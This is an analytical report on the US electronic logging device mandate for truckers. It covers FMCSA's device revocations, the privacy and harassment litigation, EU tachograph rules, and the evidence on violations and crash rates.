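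Vendors do not always understand what they did wrong. In May 2026 FMCSA removed three devices from two vendors, the makers of Safe ELD and MyLogs. According to Overdrive's *FMCSA's ELD registry cleanup*, one of the companies replied that it had already made FMCSA's requested changes and was "still trying to understand the exact remaining issues", though it had an interest in appearing cooperative. FMCSA's public notices usually give the same reason for every device, that it failed to meet the technical standard's minimum requirements, so an outsider cannot tell whether a device let carriers rewrite their logs or merely sent files in the wrong format.

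### Sixty days to replace the device

When FMCSA removed several devices from its list on 30 December 2025, it told carriers to stop using them and to record hours on paper or with logging software. It gave carriers 60 days, until the end of February, to install a listed device (FMCSA, 2025). During that time, it encouraged inspectors not to cite drivers for having no log or for using an unregistered ELD. Inspectors could instead ask for the paper log or read the hours from the revoked device's display.

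After the deadline, FMCSA considers a carrier that still uses the device to be operating without an ELD. The inspector should cite the driver for having no record of duty status and place the driver out of service, even if the log on the screen is accurate.

The same terms, including the 60-day period, applied when FMCSA removed devices in July 2024, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. If FMCSA counts the days as it did before, the period for the devices removed on 12 November 2026 ends on 11 January 2027.

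This grace period keeps honest carriers from having to park their trucks, but it also helps dishonest ones. If a vendor rewrote logs for its customers, those customers can now keep paper logs for two months, which aren't tied to the truck's movement. An inspector who reads the revoked device's display instead may see a log the vendor has already altered. A shorter period would reduce this risk, but after a large removal many carriers might not get replacements in time.

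### How many devices FMCSA has removed

FMCSA revoked 21 devices in 2024 (FreightWaves, *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025*, 2025) and 38 in 2025 (Gallagher, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*, 2026). Almost half of the 2025 revocations came late in the year, with 14 between mid-October and early December (CCJ, *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs*, 2025) and at least four more on 30 December.

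The pace increased again in 2026. FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) counted 27 removals from January to early March. Some later actions were small. For example, FleetOwner's *Carriers face enforcement risk after FMCSA revokes TruckStaff ELD* (2026) reports the revocation of one product, and its *Five electronic logging devices removed from FMCSA registry over compliance issues* (2026) reports the removal of five.

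The number of products is lower than the number of devices, because FMCSA counts every model and version separately. The nine devices it removed in February included four versions of AirELD, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes nine ELDs; carriers have 60 days to replace noncompliant devices* (2026). FMCSA's (2026) notice of 20 May lists First ELD and First ELD V2.0 as two devices.

| Date | Devices removed | Reported by |
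|---|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | 21 | FreightWaves |
| 2025, whole year | 38 | Gallagher |
| 13 January 2026 | 4 | Gallagher |
| 12 February 2026 | 9 | FreightWaves |
| 4 March 2026 | 14 | FreightWaves |
| 7 May 2026 | 3 | Overdrive |
| 20 May 2026 | 12 | FMCSA |
| June 2026 | 1 | FleetOwner |
| 9 July 2026 | 10 | Land Line |
| August 2026 | 5 | FleetOwner |
| 12 November 2026 | 133 | Lockridge |

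The 2026 actions total 191 removals. In November, FMCSA revoked 121 devices and vendors withdrew another 12, for a total of 133. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) counts only the revocations. With or without the withdrawals, the November total exceeds the 117 removals from the start of 2024 to August 2026.

Two published running totals are each one lower than the table's. On 7 May, Carrier Atlas' *FMCSA revoked 67 ELD devices in 16 months* gave a total of 67 since January 2025, compared with 68 in the table. Two weeks later Overdrive gave 79, compared with 80. The difference is probably due to Safe ELD, because the table counts its iOS and Android versions as two devices and Carrier Atlas counts them as one.

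In July, Land Line reported 82 devices removed since the start of 2025. This total must leave out the ten that FMCSA had just removed, because the table gives 81 without them and 91 with them. The remaining difference of one may come from FMCSA's own counts, since its press release of 30 December 2025 lists four devices, but its notice to carriers, *Replace revoked ELDs to remain in compliance with ELD requirements* (2025), gives five.

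These discrepancies are small compared with the size of the registry. The November removal covered about one in seven of the 955 devices listed in July. If vendors registered no new ones in the meantime, about 820 remain. The share of trucks affected could be much larger or smaller, because one listed device may serve tens of thousands of trucks and another only a few.

### How a removed device returns

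FMCSA puts a device back on the list if the vendor corrects all the faults the agency identified, which can happen quickly. FMCSA removed Forza ELD and other devices on 12 November 2026 and reinstated Forza ELD on 18 November, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026). A device reinstated within six days probably had a minor fault, or FMCSA may have made a mistake. More than 100 of the other devices were still off the list on 20 November.

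FMCSA strongly encourages carriers to replace a revoked device without waiting to see whether the vendor corrects it. Forza's device was quickly reinstated, so a customer that followed this advice on the first day would have bought new hardware unnecessarily. But if the vendor does not correct the fault, a carrier that waited has less time to find a replacement before its drivers risk out-of-service orders.

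A reinstated device can be revoked again, as PremierRide Logs was. FMCSA (2026) announced the device's removal on 13 January 2026. According to Land Line, the agency reinstated it a week later and revoked it again on 9 July. A carrier that kept PremierRide throughout would have had to switch to paper logs in January, back to the device a week later, and to paper again in July. FMCSA did not disclose its exact reasons in July, so the second revocation could have been for a fault it missed in January, a fault the vendor introduced later, or a failed correction.

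PremierRide was not the only device to return that winter. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that by 26 January, FMCSA had reinstated two of the eight devices it had removed within two weeks around the New Year. The totals in the table include devices that later returned, with PremierRide counted twice.

### The same software under another name

Software can also stay in use after a revocation because FMCSA removes models and versions from its list, not vendors or the underlying code. Each product needs its own notice, so if 30 brands sold the same faulty app, FMCSA would have to send 30 notices, and removing one brand's version would leave the other 29 on the list.

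Wilkens, NMFTA's director of cybersecurity, raised this concern in June 2026 about the dozens of registered ELDs that may run on shared platforms. Even 50 devices would be only about 5% of the registry, but the consequences could be serious if those are the platforms that let vendors rewrite logs.

Vendors can share software without breaking the rules, so a well-written platform sold under 30 names gives carriers 30 compliant devices. But vendors do not have to tell FMCSA who wrote their software, which makes related products hard to find.

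Even products with obvious links have left the list at different times. The EVO ELD 1 and EVO 2 came from the same vendor, and their identifiers, G711H2 and G711H3, differ by one character. FMCSA removed the EVO ELD 1 on 17 October 2025, according to Fleet Maintenance's *FMCSA removes five ELDs from Registered List* (2025), but did not remove the EVO 2 until 9 July 2026 (FMCSA, 2026). By then, the product had become the EV 2 and the company had changed its name from Evo ELD Inc. to Ev ELD Inc.

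FMCSA also revoked two Ontime Logs models: the "PT" in November 2025, according to Land Line's *Five ELDs get the boot as FMCSA cracks down on noncompliant devices* (2025), and the "iosix" the following July.

These gaps may have good reasons, since two models from one vendor can use different hardware and FMCSA may have found a fault in the second one only later. But customers of the first model could legally switch to the second in the meantime, and any that did had to replace their device twice in less than a year.

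FMCSA sometimes removes related products together. On 20 May 2026 it revoked Dragon ELD and Action ELD, which CCJ reported shared an address and ownership with Phoenix, the vendor in the Extra Mile case. Looking for common owners is a sensible way to find related products, but it would miss a platform that its developer sells to many unconnected companies.

### Who bears the cost

Carriers pay for a revocation even if they bought the device in good faith. They have to buy and install new hardware, train their drivers to use it and save the old logs. If this costs $250 a truck, a carrier with 20 trucks would pay $5,000. If the 133 devices removed in November also served an average of 200 trucks each, the total would be about $6.7 million.

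Some carriers deserve the expense of replacing a revoked device because they chose it to falsify their logs. But they pay no more than honest carriers, and they can look for another vendor that will help them cheat. Revocation is therefore a poor punishment for carriers, though it can still block a particular method of cheating.

A vendor mainly risks losing its listing, and with it the subscriptions of its American customers. That loss could ruin an honest company with a single product. The threat is much weaker for a vendor that can move its customers to a second registered device or register the same software under a new name, which the vetting introduced in December 2025 is supposed to prevent.

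The technical standard provides for removing a device, but not for fining or otherwise penalizing its vendor. There appears to be no public record of a vendor being fined or prosecuted over a revoked device. A vendor that knowingly certified a noncompliant device might have broken the general federal law against false statements to the government, but a prosecutor would have to prove that it knew. Carriers face a penalty of up to $10,000 for falsifying an electronic record, while a vendor that falsified the same record for them may lose only a product name.

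A carrier could try to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract. This is more likely to work against an established company than against a small one that has closed or has no office in the United States.

The main associations of large carriers and independent drivers, the American Trucking Associations (ATA) and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), supported the November removal despite the cost to their members. *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that both cited compliance and highway safety. Both also have members who lose business to carriers with falsified logs, and for many of them a fairer market may be worth more than the price of a new device. ATA also called for independent certification, which would shift some of the cost from carriers to vendors, at least initially.

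### Better policing or worse devices?

FMCSA revoked 179 devices in the first ten and a half months of 2026, more than eight times as many as in all of 2024. Most of the increase probably comes from stricter policing, since ELDs are unlikely to have become eight times worse in two years.

The timing supports this explanation. Revocations rose sharply from October 2025, shortly before FMCSA announced its new vetting process, and more than two-thirds of the 2026 revocations happened on one day. An agency reviewing its whole list could well remove many devices at once, whereas faulty devices would not all appear at the same time. The underlying problem predated the surge. According to Gallagher, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, had warned FMCSA in a 2024 crash report to tighten the ELD requirements so that carriers and drivers could not create fake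 logs.

Some of the devices removed in November may have been abandoned rather than fraudulent. FMCSA's head, Derek Barrs, told the trade press that every device on the registry must be "compliant, secure, and actively supported", Lockridge reports. According to FleetOwner, FMCSA revoked the 121 devices for failing to meet federal registration requirements. FMCSA must remove any device whose vendor does not answer a notice within 30 days, so it could clear many inactive products from the list by sending notices to their vendors. Removing them is useful because carriers should not buy devices that nobody maintains, but it would do little to reduce cheating if few trucks used them.

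Some devices probably did get worse. Vendors that edit logs on request are a more serious problem than the weak security researchers found in 2017, and inspectors now describe such editing as a routine service. Revocation counts don't measure how much this contributed, because they also depend on how many devices FMCSA examined. If it revoked 21 of 100 devices examined in 2024 and 179 of 850 in 2026, the failure rate was 21% in both years and the devices were no worse. To measure a change in quality, FMCSA would have to test a random sample of registered devices each year and publish how many failed.

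## How were objections about surveillance and privacy answered?

American truck drivers have sued twice to stop electronic recorders, and won once. OOIDA (the independent drivers' association) and a few individual drivers brought both cases in the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. They argued that carriers could use the recorders to harass drivers and that the government could use them to search drivers without a warrant.

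### The ruling of 2011

FMCSA's 2010 rule would have required a carrier to put recorders in all its trucks for two years only if a review found violations in more than 10% of its driving-time records. FMCSA expected the rule to affect about 2,800 carriers in the first year and 5,700 in each later year.

Under the law at the time, any rule requiring these recorders had to "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators", although carriers could use them to monitor productivity. Judge Wood (2011), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, found that the word "harass" appeared only once in the whole rulemaking and that the agency had written a single sentence saying it had taken the legal requirements into account. The court struck down the entire rule for this reason and did not decide the drivers' arguments about costs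 and unreasonable searches.

The court thought FMCSA should have explained how harassment differs from monitoring productivity. It also thought the agency should have examined how often carriers already harassed drivers, and what would stop them from using a device that can report in real time to do so. Commenters had told the agency that carriers with live data pressed tired drivers to keep driving.

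FMCSA's lawyers pointed to the agency's privacy assessment, but the court replied that privacy and harassment are different. For example, a dispatcher who wakes a driver to demand another 100 miles may learn nothing private about the driver.

In 2003, the agency had decided not to require recorders, partly because it wanted more time to address privacy. A different appeals court called that decision "probably flawed" the following year.

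### Congress steps in

In 2012 Congress ordered the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to require electronic logging devices. The law kept the ban on harassment, required the agency to consider drivers' privacy and limited what officials could do with the data. It also dropped the sentence that allowed carriers to monitor productivity, so FMCSA concluded it no longer had to define the boundary between productivity and harassment. The agency held two public listening sessions on harassment and surveyed drivers and carriers before it issued the 2015 rule.

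OOIDA also challenged this rule, but Judge Hamilton (2016) rejected all five of its arguments in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation*. Two of the arguments were hard to reconcile. The drivers objected that the ELD was an unconstitutional intrusion, but also that it recorded too little automatically, because they still had to enter work such as loading by hand. The court answered that a fully automatic device might need constant video or sensors on the driver's body, which would be "breathtakingly invasive". Congress had asked for privacy as well as accuracy, so FMCSA could leave some entries to the driver.

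The drivers also thought FMCSA's definition of harassment was too narrow. Under the definition, a carrier harasses a driver if it uses information from the ELD in a way that it knows or should know will make the driver break the driving limits or drive while unfit. OOIDA argued that this would not cover, for example, a carrier that pushes a driver into dangerous weather. The court thought it would, because the rule against unfit driving applies to impairment from fatigue, illness "or any other cause".

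The judges accepted the definition under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 but did not reopen earlier decisions based on it.

### Why inspectors do not need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials normally need a warrant to search business premises. Courts make an exception for "pervasively regulated" industries, on the theory that anyone who enters such a business accepts close supervision. By 2016 the Supreme Court had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It had refused to add hotels in 2015.

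The Seventh Circuit held that trucking belongs in this group, as at least six other appeals courts had done. The federal government has regulated trucking since 1935, its rules cover everything from drivers' qualifications to insurance, and heavy trucks are dangerous. The history counted because it included limits on driving hours, whereas in the hotel case, old rules requiring inns to accept all paying guests had not justified searching their guest registers.

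Even in such an industry, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions from a 1987 Supreme Court case, *New York v. Burger*.

| Condition | The court's answer for ELDs |
|---|---|
| The government has a substantial interest in the regulation | Tired truck drivers endanger the public |
| The regulation needs inspections without a warrant | Drivers often falsified paper logs, and inspectors had always read those without a warrant |
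| The rules offer a substitute for a warrant by announcing the inspection and limiting the inspector | The rules tell drivers and carriers about inspections and let officials read only ELD data, which they may use only to enforce the driving-time rules |

The court did not decide whether the mandate was itself a search. It reasoned that a search happens when an official reads the data, not when the device collects it, so electronic logging devices changed little because inspectors could already read drivers' paper logs.

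This is the most debatable step, because a paper log contains only what the driver chose to write, while an ELD records the truck's position automatically. The argument is fairly convincing for hourly positions accurate to about a mile, but it would be weaker for continuous tracking. The court stressed that FMCSA had intentionally limited the data.

The limit on official use comes partly from an FMCSA memorandum of December 2015. The agency did not need a public rulemaking to issue it and probably would not need one to withdraw it, although the limit in the 2012 law would remain.

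OOIDA asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that neither the states nor the federal government had a regulatory structure that could replace a warrant (FreightWaves, *OOIDA asks Supreme Court to review ELD mandate case*). The Court declined on 12 June 2017, which made the 2016 ruling final (Holland & Knight, 2017).

### The safeguards in the US rule

Most of the safeguards in the 2015 rule restrict officials or the ELD itself. They restrict carriers less.

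| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment ban | Adds a fine to the penalty for the underlying violation | Pressure to drive more within the limits |
| Complaint route | Lets a driver report harassment to FMCSA | Drivers who fear for their jobs may stay silent |
| Mute function | Silences the ELD while the driver is in the sleeper berth | The carrier can still call the driver's phone |
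| Coarser location | Rounds positions to about 1 mile, or 10 miles in personal use | The carrier may track the truck exactly |
| Limit on official use | Lets enforcement officers use ELD data only to check driving hours | Use by carriers, their customers and parties to lawsuits |
| Driver approval of edits | Lets the carrier propose changes but not impose them | Vendors that rewrite the log directly |
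| Access to records | Lets drivers see their own logs for six months | Logs that someone has already altered |

FMCSA also decided not to keep ELD data unless the data documents a violation, and the court in 2016 counted this as protection for drivers. But this makes fraud harder to detect. If the agency stored a copy of every log each day, a vendor could not alter last week's logs unnoticed, but the agency would also hold records of the movements of an estimated 3.5 million drivers, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

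### Have drivers used them?

The technical safeguards work without a complaint from the driver, at least on devices that work as required, but the harassment ban depends on drivers to report their carriers. FMCSA's *What are the differences between harassment and coercion?* (2017) explains that a carrier commits harassment only if the driver breaks a driving-time rule because of the carrier's actions. This makes reporting awkward, because a driver who reports harassment must also disclose a violation. A separate ban on coercion covers threats to withhold work or punish a driver, and applies to shippers and brokers as well.

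A driver who gives in to pressure and drives a twelfth hour can complain of harassment, and one who refuses and loses work can complain of coercion. The complaint rule, as published on FindLaw, requires a harassment complaint to be filed within 90 days, signed by the driver, and to include the driver's name and the facts. Drivers therefore have to put their own violation in writing, which probably deters some from complaining.

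The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the complaint system in *Motor Carrier Operations* (2023). The report lists 2,873 complaints between 2017 and 2021 from drivers who said a truck or bus company had coerced them into breaking a rule. It also lists 1,990 complaints that a company had fired someone for refusing, though the two groups may overlap. Both include complaints about matters such as defective vehicles as well as driving hours. In each group, FMCSA recorded about a quarter of the complaints as "dismissed/frivolous", the most common outcome.

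FMCSA does not record which fines resulted from which complaints, so GAO could not calculate how often complaints led to fines. Overdrive's *Cracks in the system* gives a partial answer using figures from FMCSA. About 150 of the more than 18,000 enforcement cases the agency had closed since January 2016, or less than 1%, came from coercion or harassment complaints. Some of these led only to fines for other violations. Bill Mahorney, the agency's enforcement chief, said that investigators who could not prove a driver was pressured could often prove the underlying violations.

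Harassment could be more common than the small number of fines would indicate, because some drivers may not know about the complaint system, since none of the five trucking associations GAO interviewed was aware of any outreach to drivers.

Complaints seem to have increased. FreightWaves' *Truckers are filing coercion complaints with the feds at a record pace* reports close to 500 coercion complaints in the first 14 weeks of 2022, or about 36 a week. The average in GAO's figures is 11 a week, though the two counts may define coercion differently. FMCSA's *Supporting Statement “National Consumer Complaint Database” ICR* lists 2,819 complaints for 2024 in a broader category that includes harassment, coercion, discrimination and other breaches by employers.

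FMCSA later published guidance on how to report coercion, and Overdrive relayed it to drivers in *FMCSA update on 'Prohibited Coercion of Drivers' amid widespread ELD cheating reports*. The guidance may help drivers whose carriers tell them to have their logs rewritten.

### The European limits

The EU's 2014 tachograph regulation requires member states to ensure that personal data from tachographs is used only to check compliance with the rules tachographs are used to enforce. Manufacturers must design the devices to protect privacy, and the devices may process only the data needed for those checks.

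Legislators can still add purposes, as the Parliament and the Council did in the 2020 reform when they extended the tachograph's role to other transport laws, including the limits on cabotage and the pay rules for drivers posted abroad. Version 2 records border crossings largely for this reason. Drivers who accepted the tachograph as a check on rest now carry a device that also helps enforce labour and market rules.

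The regulation requires a driver's verifiable consent before a fleet-management system or other external device may read personal data, including positions, through the tachograph's interface. When a driver first inserts a card into a vehicle unit, the unit displays a consent request, and the driver can change the answer later.

Consent is weaker protection when an employer wants the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The carrier receives the tachograph's legally required downloads whether or not the driver agrees. It can also fit a separate tracker, which falls under general data protection law.

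Remote reading is subject to limits such as the three-hour deletion rule, and carriers must tell their drivers that inspectors may read the tachograph remotely.

### A tool for the carrier as well

Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, argues in *Data Driven* (2022) that a device required for public enforcement also becomes a way for managers to control drivers. Once the law requires a connected recorder in the cab, a vendor can easily add live tracking, messages and reports on speed or braking. A dispatcher who used to rely on the driver's account of a delay can now check it on a screen. Levy also argues that the mandate treats fatigue as a problem of dishonest records, when much of it comes from pay by the mile and long unpaid waits at loading docks.

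FMCSA's rule supports the first part of this argument, since it doesn't limit how precisely carriers may track their trucks, even during personal use. ATA, the carriers' association, had welcomed imprecise location data because it would keep inspectors from learning, for instance, that a driver had visited a medical specialist. But ATA also argued that carriers' need to monitor their trucks outweighs drivers' privacy, so the employer could still learn of the visit.

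Some carriers tracked their trucks long before 2017, so the mandate did not create this kind of management. Its main effect was probably to bring the hardware to smaller carriers and independent drivers who had not wanted it.

FMCSA answered the drivers' objections by arguing that ELDs would, on balance, protect them. At the listening sessions, drivers had said that carriers sometimes pressured them to alter their paper logs. With an accurate electronic record, a driver can show a dispatcher that no driving hours are left, and a carrier that insists on more driving leaves evidence. If the device also carries messages, it may record the carrier's demand.

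This reply is strong when a driver has reached the legal limit but weak before then. A driver who felt too tired to continue after nine hours at the wheel could pretend on a paper log to have used all 11, but with an ELD the dispatcher can see that two hours remain and ask why the truck has stopped. The law still forbids the carrier to make an exhausted driver continue, but exhaustion is much harder to prove than driving past the 11-hour limit.

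The protection also disappears if the carrier can have the log rewritten, as the former Extra Mile drivers accuse that company of doing.

### Brokers start to use the data

Freight brokers, who match shippers with carriers, have found another use for ELD data. They lose money when criminals pose as a real carrier to steal a load, or when a carrier secretly passes a load to someone else. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *ELD data takes on new role in fight against freight fraud* that vehicle identification and location data from electronic logging systems are becoming another tool for verifying carriers. A broker could check, for example, whether the truck assigned to a load in Dallas was near Dallas that morning.

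Such checks benefit honest carriers, since fraudsters take their business and use their names. But some vendors are willing to falsify the data their systems produce, so a broker should not treat it as proof.

The 2012 law does not prevent a carrier from sharing its trucks' locations to win a load, because the law's limit applies to government officials. The federal ELD rule does not require the carrier to ask the driver, and FMCSA acknowledged in 2015 that it had limited authority to protect information held by third parties. In Europe, a service that took the same data through the tachograph's interface would need the driver's consent.

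## Did the mandates reduce violations and crashes?

The US mandate made logs more complete and probably reduced illegal driving, but nobody has shown that it reduced crashes. The European evidence is even weaker.

More accurate records may not reduce violations, because drivers could break the driving-time limits as often as before and simply have it recorded. Even if recorders made drivers stop on time, they might not prevent crashes, because the limits control only some causes of fatigue. For example, a driver can obey every limit and still set off at 2 a.m. after sleeping badly.

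### More complete logs

Electronic logs reduced paperwork errors. In 2011, US inspectors issued about 576,000 citations for breaches of the driving limits or badly kept logs, almost half of all driver citations, according to FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014). Lockridge's *ELD Mandate* (2022) reports that before ELDs, the vast majority of hours-of-service citations were for "form and manner" errors in how the driver filled in the log. These errors have virtually disappeared.

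In an early trial, 869 carriers agreed with FMCSA to install recorders. Their rate of out-of-service violations of the hours rules fell by 70%, but most of the violations eliminated were missing or improper logs. FMCSA estimated that the rate of violations for driving or working too long fell by 40%. If some of these carriers signed up after unusually bad inspections, their results would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

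The devices also save time. FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) estimates that a driver needs 2.5 minutes to complete a log, down from six on paper. It puts the total saving at $809 per driver a year, while a device with a mobile connection costs $419 a year. On these figures, the device would pay for itself even if it prevented no crashes. But $623 of the saving is the value of drivers' time, and a carrier that pays by the mile may not save that money.

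### Trucks that had recorders before the mandate

The 2014 report describes a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for FMCSA. Many carriers had already installed recorders voluntarily, so the researchers could compare trucks with and without them. They used records from 11 carriers, covering 15.6 billion miles, 82,943 crashes and 970 hours-of-service violations. The statistical model adjusted for year, carrier, other safety equipment and whether the truck worked long-haul or regionally.

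| Outcome | Rate for trucks with recorders, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| All crashes | 11.7% lower |
| Preventable crashes | 5.1% lower |
| Crashes that meet the federal reporting threshold | No significant difference |
| Fatigue-related crashes | No significant difference |
| Driving-related hours violations | 53% lower |
| Other hours violations | 49% lower |

The researchers attributed the missing results for serious and fatigue-related crashes to the small number of such crashes, so recorders may still have affected them. The violation figures also rest on few cases, since the data contained only one violation for every 231 truck-years.

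A bigger problem is that carriers chose which trucks got a recorder. If safer carriers adopted the devices first, their trucks would have crashed less even without them. The researchers adjusted for the carrier, which reduced this problem, but a carrier might also have put recorders in its newest trucks or given them to its best drivers. They excluded a twelfth carrier because it had singled out new drivers for the devices. The remaining sample was skewed toward large for-hire carriers, which may differ from a typical small firm.

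The crash results are also odd because preventable crashes fell by less than total crashes. A recorder that kept tired drivers off the road should mainly reduce crashes that the driver could have prevented, but unpreventable crashes must have fallen by more. If half of all crashes were preventable, the rate of unpreventable ones would have been about 18% lower for trucks with recorders. That suggests those trucks had easier routes or some other advantage that the model missed.

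Voluntary adoption can also make recorders look less useful than they are. A 2009 survey of 386 large carriers, which the report reviews, estimated that full adoption would reduce violations by only 12.4%. FMCSA expected a mandate to achieve more because it would also reach unwilling carriers, which had more violations to eliminate.

### What happened when the mandate began

The December 2017 mandate allowed a better test because it forced recorders on carriers that had not wanted them. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared these carriers with large ones that had used recorders for years. It used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts one group's change from the other's, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as bad weather, would cancel out.

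The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The university counts eight large carriers in the comparison group, while Lockridge's article mentions seven.

MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* presents the researchers' early results. Before the mandate, 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional violation, such as a false log or driving past the daily limit. The share fell to 8.0% in the first months, when enforcement was light, and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. The table compares the raw changes for these drivers with those for large carriers, whose violation figures come from Overdrive.

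| Outcome | Owner-operators | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections with an hours violation | From 10.6% to 6.0% | From 0.85% to 0.75% |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | Up 43.4% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

In the published version of the paper, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours-of-service violations after the mandate but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen.

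The fall in recorded hours violations is convincing because it came in two steps that matched the stages of enforcement and was large only among carriers new to the device. The possible increase in crashes is less certain because the researchers counted crashes, not crashes per mile. They adjusted for national freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how far small carriers drove. If owner-operators drove 10% more miles in 2018, that would account for almost all of the 11.6% increase.

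A small benefit would also be hard to detect. FMCSA had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The country had 3,608 fatal truck crashes in 2011, so preventing 26 deaths would have reduced truck-crash deaths by less than 1%. The study is therefore better evidence against a large safety benefit than against the modest one FMCSA predicted.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The 11.7% difference in the 2014 study includes minor crashes that carriers did not have to report to any authority. Scott and colleagues counted only crashes that meet the federal threshold, and for those crashes the 2014 study also found no significant difference.

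### Why drivers might speed up

Scott and colleagues explain their results by "offense displacement", the idea from criminology that when the authorities watch one offence more closely, people may commit another that is less closely watched. An ELD records driving time, but the federal standard does not require it to record speed, and most long-haul drivers earn more when they cover more miles.

Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles a day by driving 12 hours at 60 miles an hour and hiding the twelfth hour on a paper log. With an ELD, the driver must stop after 11 hours. To cover the same distance, the driver would have to average about 65 miles an hour, and so has a reason to speed, change lanes more often or follow other vehicles more closely. Balthrop told Lockridge that a device showing 20 minutes left also gives drivers an incentive to rush.

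This would explain why unsafe driving increased most among small carriers. Their drivers had broken the hours rules more often, so they lost more working time. Large carriers can also leave trailers at customers' sites and collect them later, while a small carrier's driver often has to wait for the truck to be loaded, which uses up part of the 14-hour window.

The study does not directly show that any driver sped up for this reason. Police and inspectors might have found more unsafe driving because they were looking for it, and FMCSA says that electronic logs free officers to focus on other safety matters. But closer scrutiny should also have increased violations at large carriers, where they rose by only 6.5%. Displacement remains more plausible, though new drivers at small firms could also have contributed.

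Whether this trade-off made the roads more dangerous depends on how much fatigue contributes to crashes compared with speeding. The university's summary cites research that found a limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger link between unsafe driving and those crashes. But estimates of fatigue's role vary widely.

### How critics and the regulator replied

The results first appeared in a 2019 working paper by Scott, Balthrop and Miller, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, and drew an immediate objection. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and reported a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. He suggested that violations fell because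 many ELDs come with software that lets carriers see their drivers' speed.

Both findings could be true. Bryan looked at the whole industry, so a fall at large carriers could hide a rise at small ones. Bryan's "before" period also included more than three months of the mandate and most of a winter, while the study compared roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018. Bryan did not dispute the finding on crashes.

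Overdrive noted that the working paper did not consider who was at fault in crashes. This matters less than it seems, because other motorists' mistakes should affect large and small carriers alike. Other critics told the researchers to count only fatigue-related crashes. Balthrop replied that these are hard to measure and that crashes depend on many things besides the driver, so violations are a less noisy measure of behaviour.

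The independent drivers' association, which had long opposed the mandate, welcomed the results. But in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*, the association's research foundation warned that safety advocates might cite the study to demand speed limiters.

FMCSA said in January 2019 that it had not seen the study, and pointed to its own figures. According to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, the share of inspections that found a breach of the hours rules fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018. The agency's 2023 report puts the share at about 0.77% in December 2021. The agency presents the drop from 1.19% to 0.77% as an improvement, but the share had risen since November 2018.

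These percentages are much lower than the study's because the agency counted only breaches of the driving and duty limits, not false or missing logs. A broader count gives a less favourable trend. Cullen (2023), in *FMCSA*, reports that the share of inspections with any hours-of-service violation, including ELD violations, rose from 7.6% to 8.5% after FMCSA relaxed the limits in September 2020. The truck crash rate hardly changed.

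The agency told Congress that later events made the mandate's effect on crashes difficult to isolate. It named the new limits of 2020, the exemptions during the pandemic and a national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. These events are a good reason not to blame ELDs for everything that followed, such as the 13% rise in fatal crashes involving large trucks that FreightWaves' *DOT* reports between 2020 and 2021. But they cannot explain the results of the 2021 study, because its data ended in September 2018, before any of them occurred.

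Later research on road deaths, which also used difference-in-differences, found no reduction after the mandate and a possible increase. In an Overdrive poll of drivers, cited in CCJ's *FMCSA mostly mum on ELDs safety effectiveness*, 87% of respondents reported negative effects on safety. Many owner-operators had opposed the device from the start, so the poll is better evidence of their opinion than of the device's effect on crashes.

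### Crash rates at carriers caught tampering

The CVSA study of 2 December 2026 examined ELD tampering, not the effect of the mandates. It used two years of crash records and inspection results to compare carriers that inspectors had cited for ELD tampering during the Roadcheck campaign in May with carriers they had not. The study linked tampering to a 55.7% higher rate of reportable crashes.

Inspectors placed 7.31% of the cited carriers' drivers out of service, compared with 3.42% at other carriers, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). The cited carriers' vehicles also failed inspections more often, Lockridge reports.

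The result for vehicles is the best reason to doubt that tampering explains the whole difference in crashes. Altering a log does not wear out a truck's brakes, so carriers cited for tampering may simply neglect safety in general.

Timing is also a problem, because if the two years of records ended around the time of Roadcheck, most of the crashes happened before the citation, and some may have happened before the carrier began to tamper. Inspectors also stop trucks from carriers with poor safety records more often, so a carrier with many crashes is more likely to be caught tampering. Tampering can itself put a driver out of service, so if the figures include the inspections that found it, those inspections account for part of the difference in driver out-of-service rates.

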